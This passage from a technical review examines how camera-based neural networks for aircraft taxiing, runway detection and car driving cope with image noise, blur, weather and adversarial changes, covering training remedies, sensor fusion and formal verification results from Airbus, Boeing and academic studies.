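Random noise did little harm by this measure, even at strengths near the limit of what people can read. In Udacity, the car ran out of time in five of the seven failures under Gaussian noise and left the road in only two. All eight failures under motion blur and 16 of the 17 under JPEG compression were also timeouts. The type of failure matters because a taxiing aircraft that slows down is in much less trouble than one that leaves the runway.

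Cars that completed a drive could still steer unsteadily. In Udacity, Gaussian noise raised the measure of side-to-side unsteadiness from 2.8% to 44.8%. The dangerous disturbances also differ between the two simulators, as the contrast row shows. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the cars have different dynamics. Udacity models wheel friction, while Donkey Car uses simpler motion. Each simulator also had its own trained network, so a tolerance figure is specific to the combination of network, vehicle and simulator tested.

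In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) repeated the exercise with a full-size Volkswagen. A computer in the car altered the live camera images before they reached the steering network. The car drove at 20 km/h on a street with three curves, parked cars and no lane markings. Before these drives, the researchers applied the same disturbances to a recording and measured how much the network's steering changed.

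Gaussian noise and a high-pass filter, which keeps edges and removes smooth shading, produced the same average squared steering error on the recording: 0.10, or typically about 18 degrees at the steering wheel. On the road, the car completed its route with the strongest noise but crashed after 96% of it with the strongest filter. JPEG compression produced an error of 0.35 on the recording, and its three highest strengths made the car oversteer and fail. Simulated raindrops produced an error of 0.80, but the car still completed its route with the raindrops at full strength.

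The recording was useful when the error was large. Six disturbances with an average error above 1 were fast enough to apply on the road, and all six caused failures. The recorded error gave little guidance below 1, a range that includes sensor noise, most blur and changes in brightness. However, the study made only 119 road drives across all its camera and laser-scanner disturbances, about one for each setting, so a single success at full strength could be luck.

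Finishing the route is also a loose standard. The car's average distance from the band of paths it had driven undisturbed was 0.93 m with Gaussian noise, 0.88 m with motion blur and 0.38 m with a brighter image. Darkening the image caused no failure until the highest strength, at which the car turned too little in a bend. The street and the car differ from a runway and an aircraft, but an average deviation of 0.9 m is more than half of Boeing's 1.5 m taxiing limit.

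*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider gap between tests on recorded drives and tests in which the model steers. The model receives one camera image and a text description of the car's recent motion. Shrinking the image by 75% and enlarging it again, which discards fine detail, raised the error on recorded drives by only 2.3% but lowered the safety score in an interactive simulator by 27.2%. The model can do well on recordings with little help from the image because the car's past motion is a good guide to the next few seconds there, but past motion is a poor guide when another car is stopped in the road.

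This model drove poorly even with undisturbed images, colliding in 76.6% of the interactive scenarios. Scrambling the image information in blocks raised its score by 8%, so differences of a few per cent in this test mean little, but 27.2% is well outside that range.

### Missing images

Jamwal and Chebrolu also withheld the target information at random, with a probability of 20% at each step. The reward changed by less than 2% for every controller. Gaps produced this way are nearly always short, though. In episodes of about 500 steps, a gap of five or more steps occurs about once every eight episodes. A loose cable or a stalled computer would cause a much longer gap. Jamwal and Chebrolu leave prolonged loss of the target and delayed observations for later work.

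The effect of a longer gap depends on what else the network receives. When He and colleagues removed the image throughout, the error on recorded drives rose by 7.1% and the safety score fell by 14.6%, which was less harm than the coarse image had done. The model in *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) depended much more on its cameras. When all of its images were blank, the average error of its planned path on recorded drives rose from 0.59 m to 2.76 m, and the collision rate rose from 0.09% to 1.83%. With only the front camera working, the error was 0.68 m. A blank image differs from no image because a network may treat black pixels as a dark scene and steer accordingly.

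### Noise spikes in a depth camera

Short bursts of false readings can disrupt a safety calculation as well as a steering command. In *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues (2026) flew a model aeroplane with a wingspan of about 80 cm through indoor obstacle courses. Its camera measured the distance to whatever each pixel showed. Ten times a second, a planner simulated 1,024 possible flights over the next 1.1 seconds. From these it computed an upper bound, at 95% confidence, on the probability that the aeroplane would break a constraint, for instance by coming within 0.6 m of an obstacle.

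In one flight, false depth readings in consecutive images made this bound jump. The bound accounts for uncertainty in how the aeroplane will move, but not for errors in the measured obstacle points. Here the noise presumably looked like an obstacle, which makes a planner too cautious. Noise that hid an obstacle would make the bound too low.

Polevoy and colleagues used two filters against such readings. Many false readings lay between a near object and the background, so one filter discarded pixels where the depth changed too abruptly. The other reduced the image from 80 by 60 pixels to 16 by 12 and gave each new pixel the median of the roughly 25 it replaced. A median stays within the range of the correct readings as long as fewer than half are false, so up to 12 bad pixels do limited harm, whereas every bad pixel would shift an average.

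The low resolution loses detail, so a thin pole can disappear. The camera's view is 87 degrees wide, and each of the 16 columns covers about 5.4 degrees, or nearly half a metre at a distance of 5 m. Polevoy and colleagues acknowledge this loss but found the resolution sufficient for their obstacles, which had radii of 0.2 to 0.4 m.

Three systems flew ten courses each. A network that steered directly from the depth image succeeded in 81% of simulated flights and 40% of real ones. A planner that used this network for guidance dropped only from 90% to 80%. A planner that instead combined past depth readings into a map dropped from 85% to 40%. A map keeps a record of obstacles after the camera turns away from them, but some brief noise also got through the filters and stayed in the map. Sensor noise may not explain the whole drop, because the simulated aeroplane also handled somewhat differently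 from the real one.

### What shrinking does to noise on the runway

The Stanford taxi network also works on a very small image, but it averages the 16 brightest pixels in each 256-pixel box instead of taking the median. A painted line that covers only 16 of those pixels would not affect the median. Averaging the brightest pixels keeps the line visible, but it treats noise in an unusual way.

Suppose that every pixel has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. An average of all 256 pixels has a standard deviation of σ/√256, or 0.06σ, and no bias. Choosing the 16 brightest favours pixels whose noise happens to be positive, so the result is too bright. The size of this bias depends on how many pixels compete for the 16 places:

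| Content of the box | Average used | Upward bias | Remaining random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tarmac | All 256 pixels | None | 0.06σ |
| Plain tarmac | 16 brightest | 1.95σ | 0.14σ |
| Bright line covering 64 pixels | 16 brightest | 1.25σ | 0.18σ |
| Bright line covering 16 pixels | 16 brightest | None | 0.25σ |

Averaging removes most of the random error in all four cases, but selection brightens plain tarmac more than a thin line. The last step of the Stanford procedure shifts the whole image so that its mean is 0.5. This would cancel the brightening if it were uniform. But if most boxes contain plain tarmac, the shift darkens the entire image by almost 1.95σ, leaving a box with a thin line darker than it would have been without noise. The random noise therefore causes a systematic error, reducing the contrast between line and tarmac by about 1.95σ in every frame.

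The contrast lost to noise hardly matters in good light. When noise is 1% of the signal, a mid-grey pixel has a σ of 0.005 and the line loses 0.01 of contrast. In dim light, when noise is 11% of the signal and the camera amplifies the image back to normal brightness, σ is 0.055 and the line loses about 0.11. By comparison, Julian and colleagues could steer the aircraft off the taxiway with carefully chosen changes of 0.028 per pixel. The 0.11 figure is probably too high for a real camera, because the earlier resizing and conversion to grey average out some noise, and the texture of real tarmac already brightens its boxes, so added noise brightens them less.

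Tests can easily miss this effect. Julian and colleagues also tried random changes of up to 0.035 per pixel, picking the most harmful of 5,000 samples for each image, and the aircraft never went more than 5 m from the centreline. But they added these changes to the small image, after the brightest pixels had been selected, and *SAVER* added its random noise at the same stage. Adding noise to the full camera image would test the shrinking step too.

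Networks cope best with low resolution if they have trained with it. The Stanford network learned from images of 8 by 16 pixels and steers well with them, whereas the model of He and colleagues had trained on sharp images before it received coarse ones. But no training can make up for shrinking an image too far. Once the runway is less than ten pixels wide, as it can be several kilometres before landing, the network needs all the detail that remains.

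### Training on disturbed images

Noise augmentation is the simplest remedy. Engineers add noise to the training images but leave the correct answers unchanged, so the network learns to rely on features that survive the noise. The trained network needs no extra computation in flight.

Too much noise in training has a cost on clean images, and a simple case shows why. Suppose the network is linear and the aircraft's position in the training data has a standard deviation of s. Suppose also that pixel noise would give an unbiased position estimate an error with standard deviation e. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is then not the unbiased one. It reports only a fraction

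s² / (s² + e²)

of the true distance from the centreline. With s = 2 m and e = 1 m the fraction is 0.8. A linear network keeps this habit on a clear day, so a constant error that would have left the aircraft 1 m from the line leaves it 1.25 m away. A larger, nonlinear network can learn to recognise a noisy image and hold back only then, but nothing in the training guarantees that it will.

Lambertenghi and colleagues measured the effect of such training in a 2025 simulator study. They let the steering network drive two new roads with disturbed images while a conventional controller with access to the car's true position recorded the correct commands. They then trained the network on these examples for one pass and tested it on separate roads in weather generated by the simulator.

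| Simulated weather | Roads completed before | Roads completed after |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64% | 78% |
| Dawn | 57% | 64% |
| Rain | 42% | 78% |
| Snow | 35% | 78% |
| Fog | 14% | 57% |

The paper also reports an increase from 5% to 85% for a dark, overcast sky. The 5% looks like a misprint, because the same table lists seven failures before training, which would correspond to about 50% in the other rows.

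The network also improved in clear weather, which suggests that some of the benefit came from the extra driving examples rather than the disturbances. Training a second copy of the network on clean images of the same new roads would have separated the two effects. But the network steered less smoothly in clear weather, with side-to-side unsteadiness on completed roads rising from 2.3% to 5.2%.

The training disturbances included artificial fog, snow and changes in brightness along with noise and blur. The study therefore shows that training on crude imitations of weather helps a network handle a simulator's more realistic weather, but not whether training on pixel noise alone would prepare it for fog. In their road study, Lambertenghi and colleagues added one disturbed copy of every training image. The retrained network coped better with real rain, glare and similar conditions and kept its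 performance in normal ones. Raindrops and sun glare were again among the artificial disturbances, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of noise either.

Results without noise training give reason to doubt that robustness to one disturbance carries over to others. In Udacity, the network that completed every drive with Poisson noise completed only 30% with artificial snow and 54% with fog. Poisson noise changes each pixel independently, so a network can average it out over a region. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole region, so averaging doesn't help. A developer who expects several kinds of disturbance should train on all of them and test on at least one other kind left out of training.

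Adapting a network to a known disturbance can improve its tolerance further. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a driving model first adjusted itself using part of the corrupted test data. On average, this halved a measure of path error under corruption and cut the corresponding collision measure by 31%. Testing took about 10% longer. Aircraft can't rely on this preparation, because they may encounter a disturbance for the first time on the approach.

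### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training replaces random disturbances with the most harmful ones. If f is the network, w its adjustable constants, x an image, y the correct answer and L the penalty for an error, training looks for

min over w of the average of [ max over |η| ≤ δ of L(f(x + η; w), y) ]

where η is a change to the image and the condition |η| ≤ δ applies to every pixel separately. The inner maximum finds the worst change for each image and the outer minimum adjusts the network to withstand it. In practice, software approximates the inner maximum by taking several small steps, each of which moves the pixels in the direction that increases the error fastest. With seven steps, training takes roughly eight times as long. The finished network runs as fast as before.

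The method can make the network perform worse on clean images. If a faint edge line is less than 2δ brighter than the tarmac, the worst change can erase it by darkening the line and brightening the tarmac. The network then learns to ignore faint lines, even those that would be useful in an undisturbed image, so δ has to reflect disturbances that can really happen. Training also doesn't guarantee robustness, because it searches for the worst change in a few small steps and may miss it.

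Randomised smoothing does give one, of a statistical kind. The software makes many copies of the camera image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and lets the network vote. Suppose the question is whether the aircraft is left or right of the centreline. If the winning answer has a probability of at least p₁ under this noise and the other answer at most p₂, then the vote cannot change for any disturbance smaller than the certified radius

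R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the Gaussian distribution. The size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, so R limits the total change rather than the change in each pixel.

With σ = 0.1, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is 0.23. Spread evenly over the 128 pixels of the Stanford image, this allows a change of about 0.02 in each. A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels has 216,000 values, and the same radius allows only 0.0005 in each, about an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. More noise gives a larger radius, but only if the network still answers correctly with that noise, so smoothing usually requires noise augmentation first. Near the centreline the votes are almost evenly split and the radius drops to nearly zero. (A wrong answer does little harm there.)

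The software also has to run the network on many copies of each image. To show with 99.9% confidence that p₁ is at least 0.99, it needs 688 copies, and the network must give the same answer for all of them. At ten images a second, that is nearly 7,000 runs per second, which is easy for a network with 32 nonlinear units but hard for one with millions of constants. For a steering angle, which is a number, the software can use the median of the network's outputs instead of a majority vote, with a similar guarantee that the median stays between two percentiles of those outputs.

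### Filtering over time and adding other sensors

Averaging the estimates from several images reduces independent errors. In the taxiing model, which takes ten images a second, averaging over ten images cuts a random position error from 1 m to 0.32 m but makes the information 0.45 seconds older on average. The aircraft's path hardly improves, because such rapid errors scatter it by only 0.09 m even without averaging. Averaging mainly steadies the steering, reducing the typical random command from 0.74 to 0.23 degrees. It does not help against a shadow that lasts ten seconds.

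Inertial sensors allow longer averages with less delay, because software can predict the new position from their measurements and use each image only for a small correction. The drone with motion sensors in *Learning to Fly* shows how much these sensors can help. But their estimates drift, so the software still needs the camera or another reference to correct them. It also has to know exactly when the camera took each picture, and Ingenuity's sixth flight went wrong because the software had the wrong times.

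A satellite receiver can supply a position that doesn't depend on lighting or runway markings. Suppose the camera's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m and the satellite receiver's 1 m, and the two errors are independent. The best combination weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance, which gives the camera 80% of the weight and a combined error of 0.45 m. If glare raises the camera's error to 3 m, the old weights give a combined error of 2.4 m, far worse than the satellite receiver alone. Recalculating the weights lowers it to 0.95 m. Combining the sensors therefore helps in bad conditions only if the system detects that one of them has become less accurate. Relying on satellites also defeats part of the purpose of using a camera, which is to land without outside equipment.

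Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, found the same pattern with a camera and a laser scanner on a simulated car. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. With a corrupted camera and a working scanner, the scores were:

| System | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Camera only | 18.4 |
| Both sensors, equal weights | 14.7 |
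| TransFuser, an established fusion network | 32.1 |
| Both sensors, weighted by estimated reliability | 42.6 |

Equal weighting did no better than the corrupted camera alone, and may have done worse, since scores varied by about six points between runs. The best system estimates how reliable each region of the image is and reduces the influence of damaged regions. Tao and colleagues taught it to do this by artificially damaging training images and recording where the damage was. When mud covers part of the image, the system can still use the rest.

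A colour shift raised the system's estimate of unreliability to only 1.1 times the normal value, while the other 12 kinds of damage each raised it to at least 3.2 times. That may be harmless if the colour shift doesn't affect the driving either, but Tao and colleagues did not test this separately. Their comparison covers only corrupted sensors, so it doesn't show whether the extra caution makes the driving worse when both sensors work well.

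## What can be proved about the response to a single disturbed image?

However many disturbed images a developer tries, an untried one may still fool the network. For a single starting image, a verifier can sometimes rule this out by covering every change up to a given size at once. The property it checks is usually local robustness. Take a camera image x₀, a pixel bound δ and a network f that outputs a number, such as a rudder command. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

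|f(x) − f(x₀)| < ε for every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ δ at every pixel i

where ε is the change in output that the engineer is willing to accept. For a network that sorts images into classes, the condition is that x and x₀ get the same class.

This definition compares the network's output for the disturbed image with its output for the original image, not with the correct output. A network that always outputs zero is therefore locally robust for every δ, even though it cannot steer. A proof of robustness is only useful alongside evidence that the network is accurate.

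### Worst-case changes and random changes

Local robustness is far more demanding than a test with random noise because it must hold for every image the definition covers. Most of the networks in this section consist of weighted sums and ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For small enough changes around one image, such a network nearly always behaves like a linear function. If pixel i has weight wᵢ and changes by ηᵢ, the output changes by the sum of wᵢηᵢ over all pixels.

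In the worst case, every pixel value changes by δ in the direction given by the sign of its weight, which moves the output by δ × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). If the signs of the changes are random instead, the standard deviation of the output is δ × √(w₁² + … + wₙ²). When all n weights have the same size, the worst-case change is √n times this standard deviation. The ratio is about 11 for the earlier example with 128 pixels, 32 for a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, and 465 for a colour image of 360 by 200. Unequal weights make the ratio smaller, and it falls to 1 if the output depends on a single pixel value.

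With 128 equal weights, a random choice of signs reaches even half of the worst case about once in 150 million tries. A network for which the proof fails at some disturbance size δ may therefore be little affected by random sensor noise of that size.

### How a verifier works

Two pixels are enough to show the method. Suppose neighbouring pixels a and b are both 0.5, and a tiny network measures the contrast between them, whichever is brighter:

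h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), output = h₁ + h₂

The undisturbed output is 0. With δ = 0.1, can the output reach 0.3?

The simplest verifier computes an interval for each value in the network. Each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so a − b lies between −0.2 and 0.2. After the ReLU, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2, so their sum lies between 0 and 0.4. Since 0.4 is more than 0.3, this calculation doesn't prove that the sum stays within 0.3, but it doesn't show that any image exceeds 0.3 either. h₁ and h₂ can never both be 0.2, because one is positive only when a is brighter and the other only when b is brighter. The verifier misses this because it adds the two intervals as if h₁ and h₂ could vary independently.

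Splitting into cases restores the fact that h₁ and h₂ are never both positive. If a is at least as bright as b, h₂ is 0, and if b is brighter, h₁ is 0. In both cases the output is at most 0.2. The two cases cover every allowed image, so the output never reaches 0.3 and the property is proved. If the limit had been 0.15, the image with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 would have been a counterexample.

Many verifiers also replace the intervals with straight-line bounds. For an input z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 0.2)/2. Applying this to both units gives

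output ≤ (a − b + 0.2)/2 + (b − a + 0.2)/2 = 0.2

The pixels cancel, so the bound is exact without splitting. In a deep network, each straight-line approximation leaves some slack, which builds up from layer to layer, so splitting becomes necessary again.

Each split can double the number of cases, so the Stanford network's 32 units could in principle require 2³², or about four billion. The real number is usually far smaller, because many units keep the same sign over a small range of images and the verifier stops dividing a case once its bounds settle it. But no known method stays fast on every large network. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues point out in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* that the problem is NP-complete.

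Given enough time and memory, a complete method always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Incomplete methods are faster because they compute bounds without checking every case, but they may return no answer, as the intervals did above. Either kind is sound if it never confirms a false property. The best current tools combine fast bounds with splitting. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). With a time limit, even a complete method can end without an answer, and for camera networks it often does.

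### A classifier for objects on the runway

The most detailed published trial on an aircraft maker's own images comes from Airbus and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) studied a prototype that identifies objects near a taxiing aircraft to relieve the pilots, but does not steer. The images come from video Airbus recorded on 400 flights over two years. Software cuts out a greyscale square of 224 by 224 pixels around an object and shrinks it to 32 by 32. A network with about 8,000 ReLUs then labels it as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or no object. The network classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%), and the researchers tried to prove robustness for those 1,145.

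They defined three disturbances. Noise may change each pixel separately by up to ε. (Here ε limits the change to the input, which the definition above calls δ.) A brightness change adds the same number, between −β and β, to every pixel. A contrast change multiplies each pixel's difference from a fixed grey level of 0.2585 by a factor between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

The researchers tested changes in brightness and contrast without building a new verifier. For brightness, they put an extra layer in front of the network that takes the brightness shift as an input and adds it to every pixel. Letting the pixels vary as well tests noise and brightness together. Contrast is harder to combine with noise because the contrast factor multiplies the pixel values, and verifiers generally cannot handle the product of two varying quantities. The researchers therefore tested contrast alone, building a separate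 network for each image.

The table gives the share of images for which the verifier, Marabou, proved that no allowed change alters the class. It covers the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within 80 hours.

| Noise per pixel | No brightness change | Brightness up to ±0.1 | Brightness up to ±0.3 | Brightness up to ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 92% | 87% |
| Up to ±0.05 | 21% | 18% | 9% | 5% |
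| Up to ±0.1 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

For contrast alone, the share was 96% at γ = 0.1, 73% at 0.5 and 21% at 0.9.

An image may be robust even if there is no proof that it is. With noise of 0.05 and no brightness change, Marabou proved 235 images robust and found counterexamples for 325. It returned no result for the other 537, so the true share of robust images could be anywhere from 21% to 70%. At 0.1 the uncertainty is smaller, since counterexamples exist for at least 76% of the images.

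Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. A noise limit of 0.05 allows adding 0.05 to every pixel, so the network can't be more robust to noise than to a brightness change of the same size. The size of the gap is still informative, because a brightness shift ten times as large did much less harm.

The paper also discusses its noise results in terms of thermal noise and other sensor faults. That reading seems too pessimistic, because the verifier searches for the worst possible pattern over 1,024 pixels, and for equal weights that pattern has 32 times the typical effect of a random one. The brightness results have a different weakness, which is that the formula doesn't cut values off at black and white as a camera would, so the largest shifts include images that no camera could produce.

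Checking every combination would have taken 29 calls to the verifier per image, each with a time limit of 6.25 hours. The researchers made fewer calls because a counterexample at one level of disturbance also applies at every higher level, and a proof also covers every lower level. Proofs for noise of 0.1 took 31 minutes on average, compared with just over a minute for brightness alone.

Their procedure starts with the most noise and the smallest brightness change. If Marabou finds a counterexample, every larger brightness change at that noise level must also fail, so the procedure moves down to the next noise level. If Marabou finds a proof, all lower noise levels are also safe at that brightness, so the procedure moves to the next brightness value. The procedure therefore follows the boundary between safe and unsafe settings, and the number of calls grows with the length of the grid's sides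 rather than its area. It took 13,231 calls, and the remaining 59% of the answers followed from those results. For contrast, which has only one setting, repeatedly halving the range avoided 62% of the calls.

Robustness is much harder to prove for larger images. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues analysed a Boeing classifier with about 100,000 units that reads colour images of 255 by 255 pixels. With a pixel bound of 0.0001, their verifier proved the classifier robust on all 20 test images, in about 42 minutes each. With a bound of 0.001, it proved robustness on six images, found counterexamples for two and timed out on 12. With a bound of 0.01, it proved robustness on none and found counterexamples for ten.

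### Finding the runway and its corners

In the landing systems described earlier, one network draws a box around the runway and a second finds features inside the box. Researchers have tried to verify both.

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, measures how well the box a network predicts around an object matches the true box. The score is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. An existing verifier first finds an interval for the position of each of the predicted box's four edges. The paper's new method, IBP IoU, then finds the lowest score that any box within those intervals could have.

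Plain interval arithmetic gives a loose bound on the score, for the same reason as in the two-pixel example. Suppose the true box is 10 pixels wide and the predicted box matches it except at the right edge, which may lie up to 2 pixels too far in or out. The score is 8/10 if the edge is 2 pixels too far in and 10/12 if it is 2 pixels too far out, so it is never below 0.8. Interval arithmetic puts the shared width between 8 and 10 and the total width between 8 and 14, then divides 8 by 14 to get a lower bound of 0.57. This is too low because it combines the measurements of a short box with those of a long one. Cohen and colleagues instead use the fact that the score falls whenever an edge moves away from its correct place. The worst box therefore has every edge at one end of its interval, which leaves at most 16 boxes to check.

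The test used 40 synthetic images of the approach to Reykjavík's domestic airport, in clear weather and 0.6 to 2 km from the runway. The network was small and took colour images of 256 by 256 pixels as input. A proof required a worst score of at least 0.5.

| Disturbance | Proved with interval arithmetic for the score | Proved with the exact worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 0.0004 | 25% | 97% |
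| Noise up to 0.0008 | 0% | 28% |
| Brightness up to 0.004 | 78% | 94% |
| Brightness up to 0.008 | 11% | 67% |
| Contrast up to 0.01 | 69% | 83% |
| Contrast up to 0.03 | 13% | 38% |

Both columns show results for the same network, with the same straight-line bounds for its edges. Only the last step of the mathematics differs, so a low percentage can be due to a weak method as well as a weak network. When the researchers used plain intervals for the network itself, they could not prove any box stable.

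The noise limits are tiny. One step of brightness in an ordinary digital image is 1/255, or about 0.004, which is ten times the noise in the first row. The proofs failed more often far from the runway. With a brightness change of 0.002, the guaranteed score on one distant image fell to 0.34. Cohen and colleagues treat this as a design flaw in what they call a toy model.

A score of 0.5 may not be good enough for landing either. A box that exactly fits the nearer half of the runway scores about 0.5 but cuts off the two far corners. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* warns that position estimates become unreliable with fewer than three visible corners, so it also requires the box to contain the whole runway.

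The main study of the second network is *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023). Boeing's network finds 16 points on the runway, four at its corners and 12 on the painted markings. It has 75 layers and about 1.6 million nonlinear units, and takes a greyscale image of 112 by 112 pixels as input, shrunk from 4,000 by 3,096. For each point, it outputs a map of how likely each pixel is to be the point's location, and software picks the most likely pixel. Kouvaros and colleagues tried to prove that none of the 16 detected points moves at all when the image is disturbed.

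The verifier, VENUS, splits ReLUs into cases and computes a bound for each case. After a set amount of splitting, it passes any unresolved cases to a general-purpose optimiser. To cope with such a large network, the researchers made VENUS compute quick, loose bounds first to identify the units that cannot change sign, then use more precise calculations only for the rest. The verifier had up to three hours for each of 20 randomly chosen images.

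| Disturbance | Proved | Counterexample | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise up to 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Brightness up to 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness up to 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast up to 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast up to 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |

The proved noise limit is about 400,000 times smaller than one brightness step, so it has no practical value by itself. But there are no results between that limit and 0.001, so the network's real tolerance could lie anywhere in that range, which spans a factor of 100,000. The requirement is also strict, because if two neighbouring pixels are almost equally likely to be a corner, a minute change can switch the network's choice from one to the other. However, a shift of one pixel in the small image corresponds to about 36 pixels in the original, so it isn't trivial.

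Robustness was much easier to prove when the noise was restricted to small areas around the 16 points. With areas of size 2 and noise up to 0.01, VENUS proved every image robust, but with areas of size 64 it proved none. A small patch of noise is a fair model of dirt or a worn marking, but a less accurate model of sensor noise, which affects the whole image.

Cohen and colleagues suggest combining the two sets of results by taking the smaller limit for each disturbance. For noise, their detector tolerates 0.0002 and Boeing's network 0.00000001, so the pair would tolerate 0.00000001. They call this combination naive, and it has a gap because Boeing's network receives only the part of the image inside the detector's box. If noise shifts the box slightly, the cropped image changes far more than the noise alone would change it, and the proof for Boeing's network no longer applies.

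Limiting each point's movement separately also ignores how the position calculation combines the points. If both edges of the runway appear two pixels too far left, the estimated position may change little. If each edge moves two pixels outward, the runway looks wider and the aircraft seems closer. A separate limit for each point has to forbid both errors, even though the first may matter little. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) starts from the accuracy that the whole system needs, divides the permitted error among the points, and identifies the resulting overcaution as something to improve.

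Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, check all the points together. They compute a set that contains every likelihood map the network could produce, then use an optimiser to search for one in which the points break a joint limit. If none exists, the network is robust. If the optimiser finds one, the result is "unknown", because the set also contains maps the network can't produce. They report that this works even with strict error limits, where checking each point separately fails.

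### What a bound on each pixel leaves out

A pixel bound is a poor description of many real disturbances, such as blur. Suppose a painted line is 0.4 brighter than the tarmac. Blurring the picture can change pixels at the edge of the line by about 0.2, so δ has to be at least 0.2 to include blur. But δ = 0.2 also allows a change that darkens the line by 0.2 and brightens the tarmac by 0.2, which erases the line, so no network that relies on the line could pass. Glare and raindrops require an even larger δ, since they can change a pixel from dark to white. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, make the general point that a large enough bound may include the real disturbance, but it also includes so much else that a proof becomes impossible.

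A proof also applies only to images close to the one it starts from. The studies above cover between 20 and 1,145 images each, with wide gaps between the images. If the aircraft moves sideways just far enough to shift that painted line by one pixel, the pixels at the line's edge change by 0.4, eight times the noise limit of 0.05 at which most of the Airbus proofs already failed. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) contrasts this limited coverage with the stable behaviour that aviation regulators ask for across all the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

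A proof about one image also does not limit the aircraft's path, because an error slightly smaller than ε can push the aircraft the same way in every frame. Testers can still use a failed proof, because the counterexample is a disturbance they can apply directly in a simulated run.

### Disturbances described by a few numbers

The objection about blur applies to the pixel bound, not to verification in general. A brightness change varies by one number, while pixel noise in the Airbus images varies by 1,024, and the verifier could handle brightness changes ten times as large as the pixel noise. If other real disturbances also depend on only a few numbers, a verifier can cover those numbers and leave out the patterns that never occur.

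A tester can check some kinds of blur exhaustively, without a verifier. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) considers blurs that replace each pixel with the average of a square around it. The square's width is a whole number of pixels and can't exceed the image's width, so a 32 by 32 image has only 31 blurred versions, and the tester can run the network on all of them.

*veriFIRE* (2026), a study of a wildfire detector, describes the continuously varying blur of a real lens with four numbers: two for the target's offset, one for the spread of the blur and one for the target's brightness. The sensor manufacturer supplied an exact formula, but it contains operations that verifiers don't support. The researchers therefore trained a small network to approximate the formula, placed it in front of the detector and verified the two as one network. The proof applies to this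 approximation rather than to the formula itself. The researchers argue that the difference is negligible compared with the sensor's own noise, which is plausible but rests on measurement, not proof.

Durand and colleagues, from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, treat small camera movements in this way. Six numbers describe any movement, three for position and three for rotation. If the scene is flat, as a runway nearly is, these numbers determine exactly where each point moves in the image. As the camera turns, a given pixel might change from black tarmac to a white line and then to grey. The method samples the pixel's value at different angles and draws straight-line bounds above and below the curve of value against angle. It then calculates how fast the value can change and shifts the bounds outwards where necessary, so that the curve never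 crosses them between the sampled angles.

They applied the method to a network that judges whether the runway is visible, which would help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They could certify only 16% of the test images for camera shifts of up to 10 cm, and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree. The developers had not trained this network for robustness. Some of the images that could not be certified may still be safe, because the bounds include pixel values that no camera movement produces. For a network that estimates position, they would have to prove a different property, since the correct output changes when the camera moves.

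Robustness is easier to prove over narrow ranges. On a network that reads handwritten digits, Durand and colleagues certified 76% of images for rotations of up to 1 degree, 25% for 5 degrees and none for 10. A developer can divide a wide range into narrow ones and prove each separately, but the number of pieces grows quickly. In *LARD 2.0*, a set of synthetic landing images, an aircraft more than 4.5 km from the runway can point up to 24 degrees to either side, bank up to 30 degrees either way and pitch between 15 degrees down and 5 degrees up. Dividing these ranges into one-degree pieces would produce 48 × 60 × 20, or 57,600, pieces for just one aircraft position and one kind of light.

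## How do testers find the most dangerous sequence of image disturbances?

A verifier can find the worst change to a single image, but driving an aircraft off the runway takes a series of changes, and the most harmful change at each moment depends on where the earlier ones have taken the aircraft. Testers therefore look for harmful sequences in a simulator, using a general technique called falsification, which automatically searches for conditions under which a system breaks its requirement. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) describes a search that tries an input, measures how close the system came to a violation and adjusts the input, repeating these steps until it finds a violation or uses up its budget.

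### Adaptive stress testing

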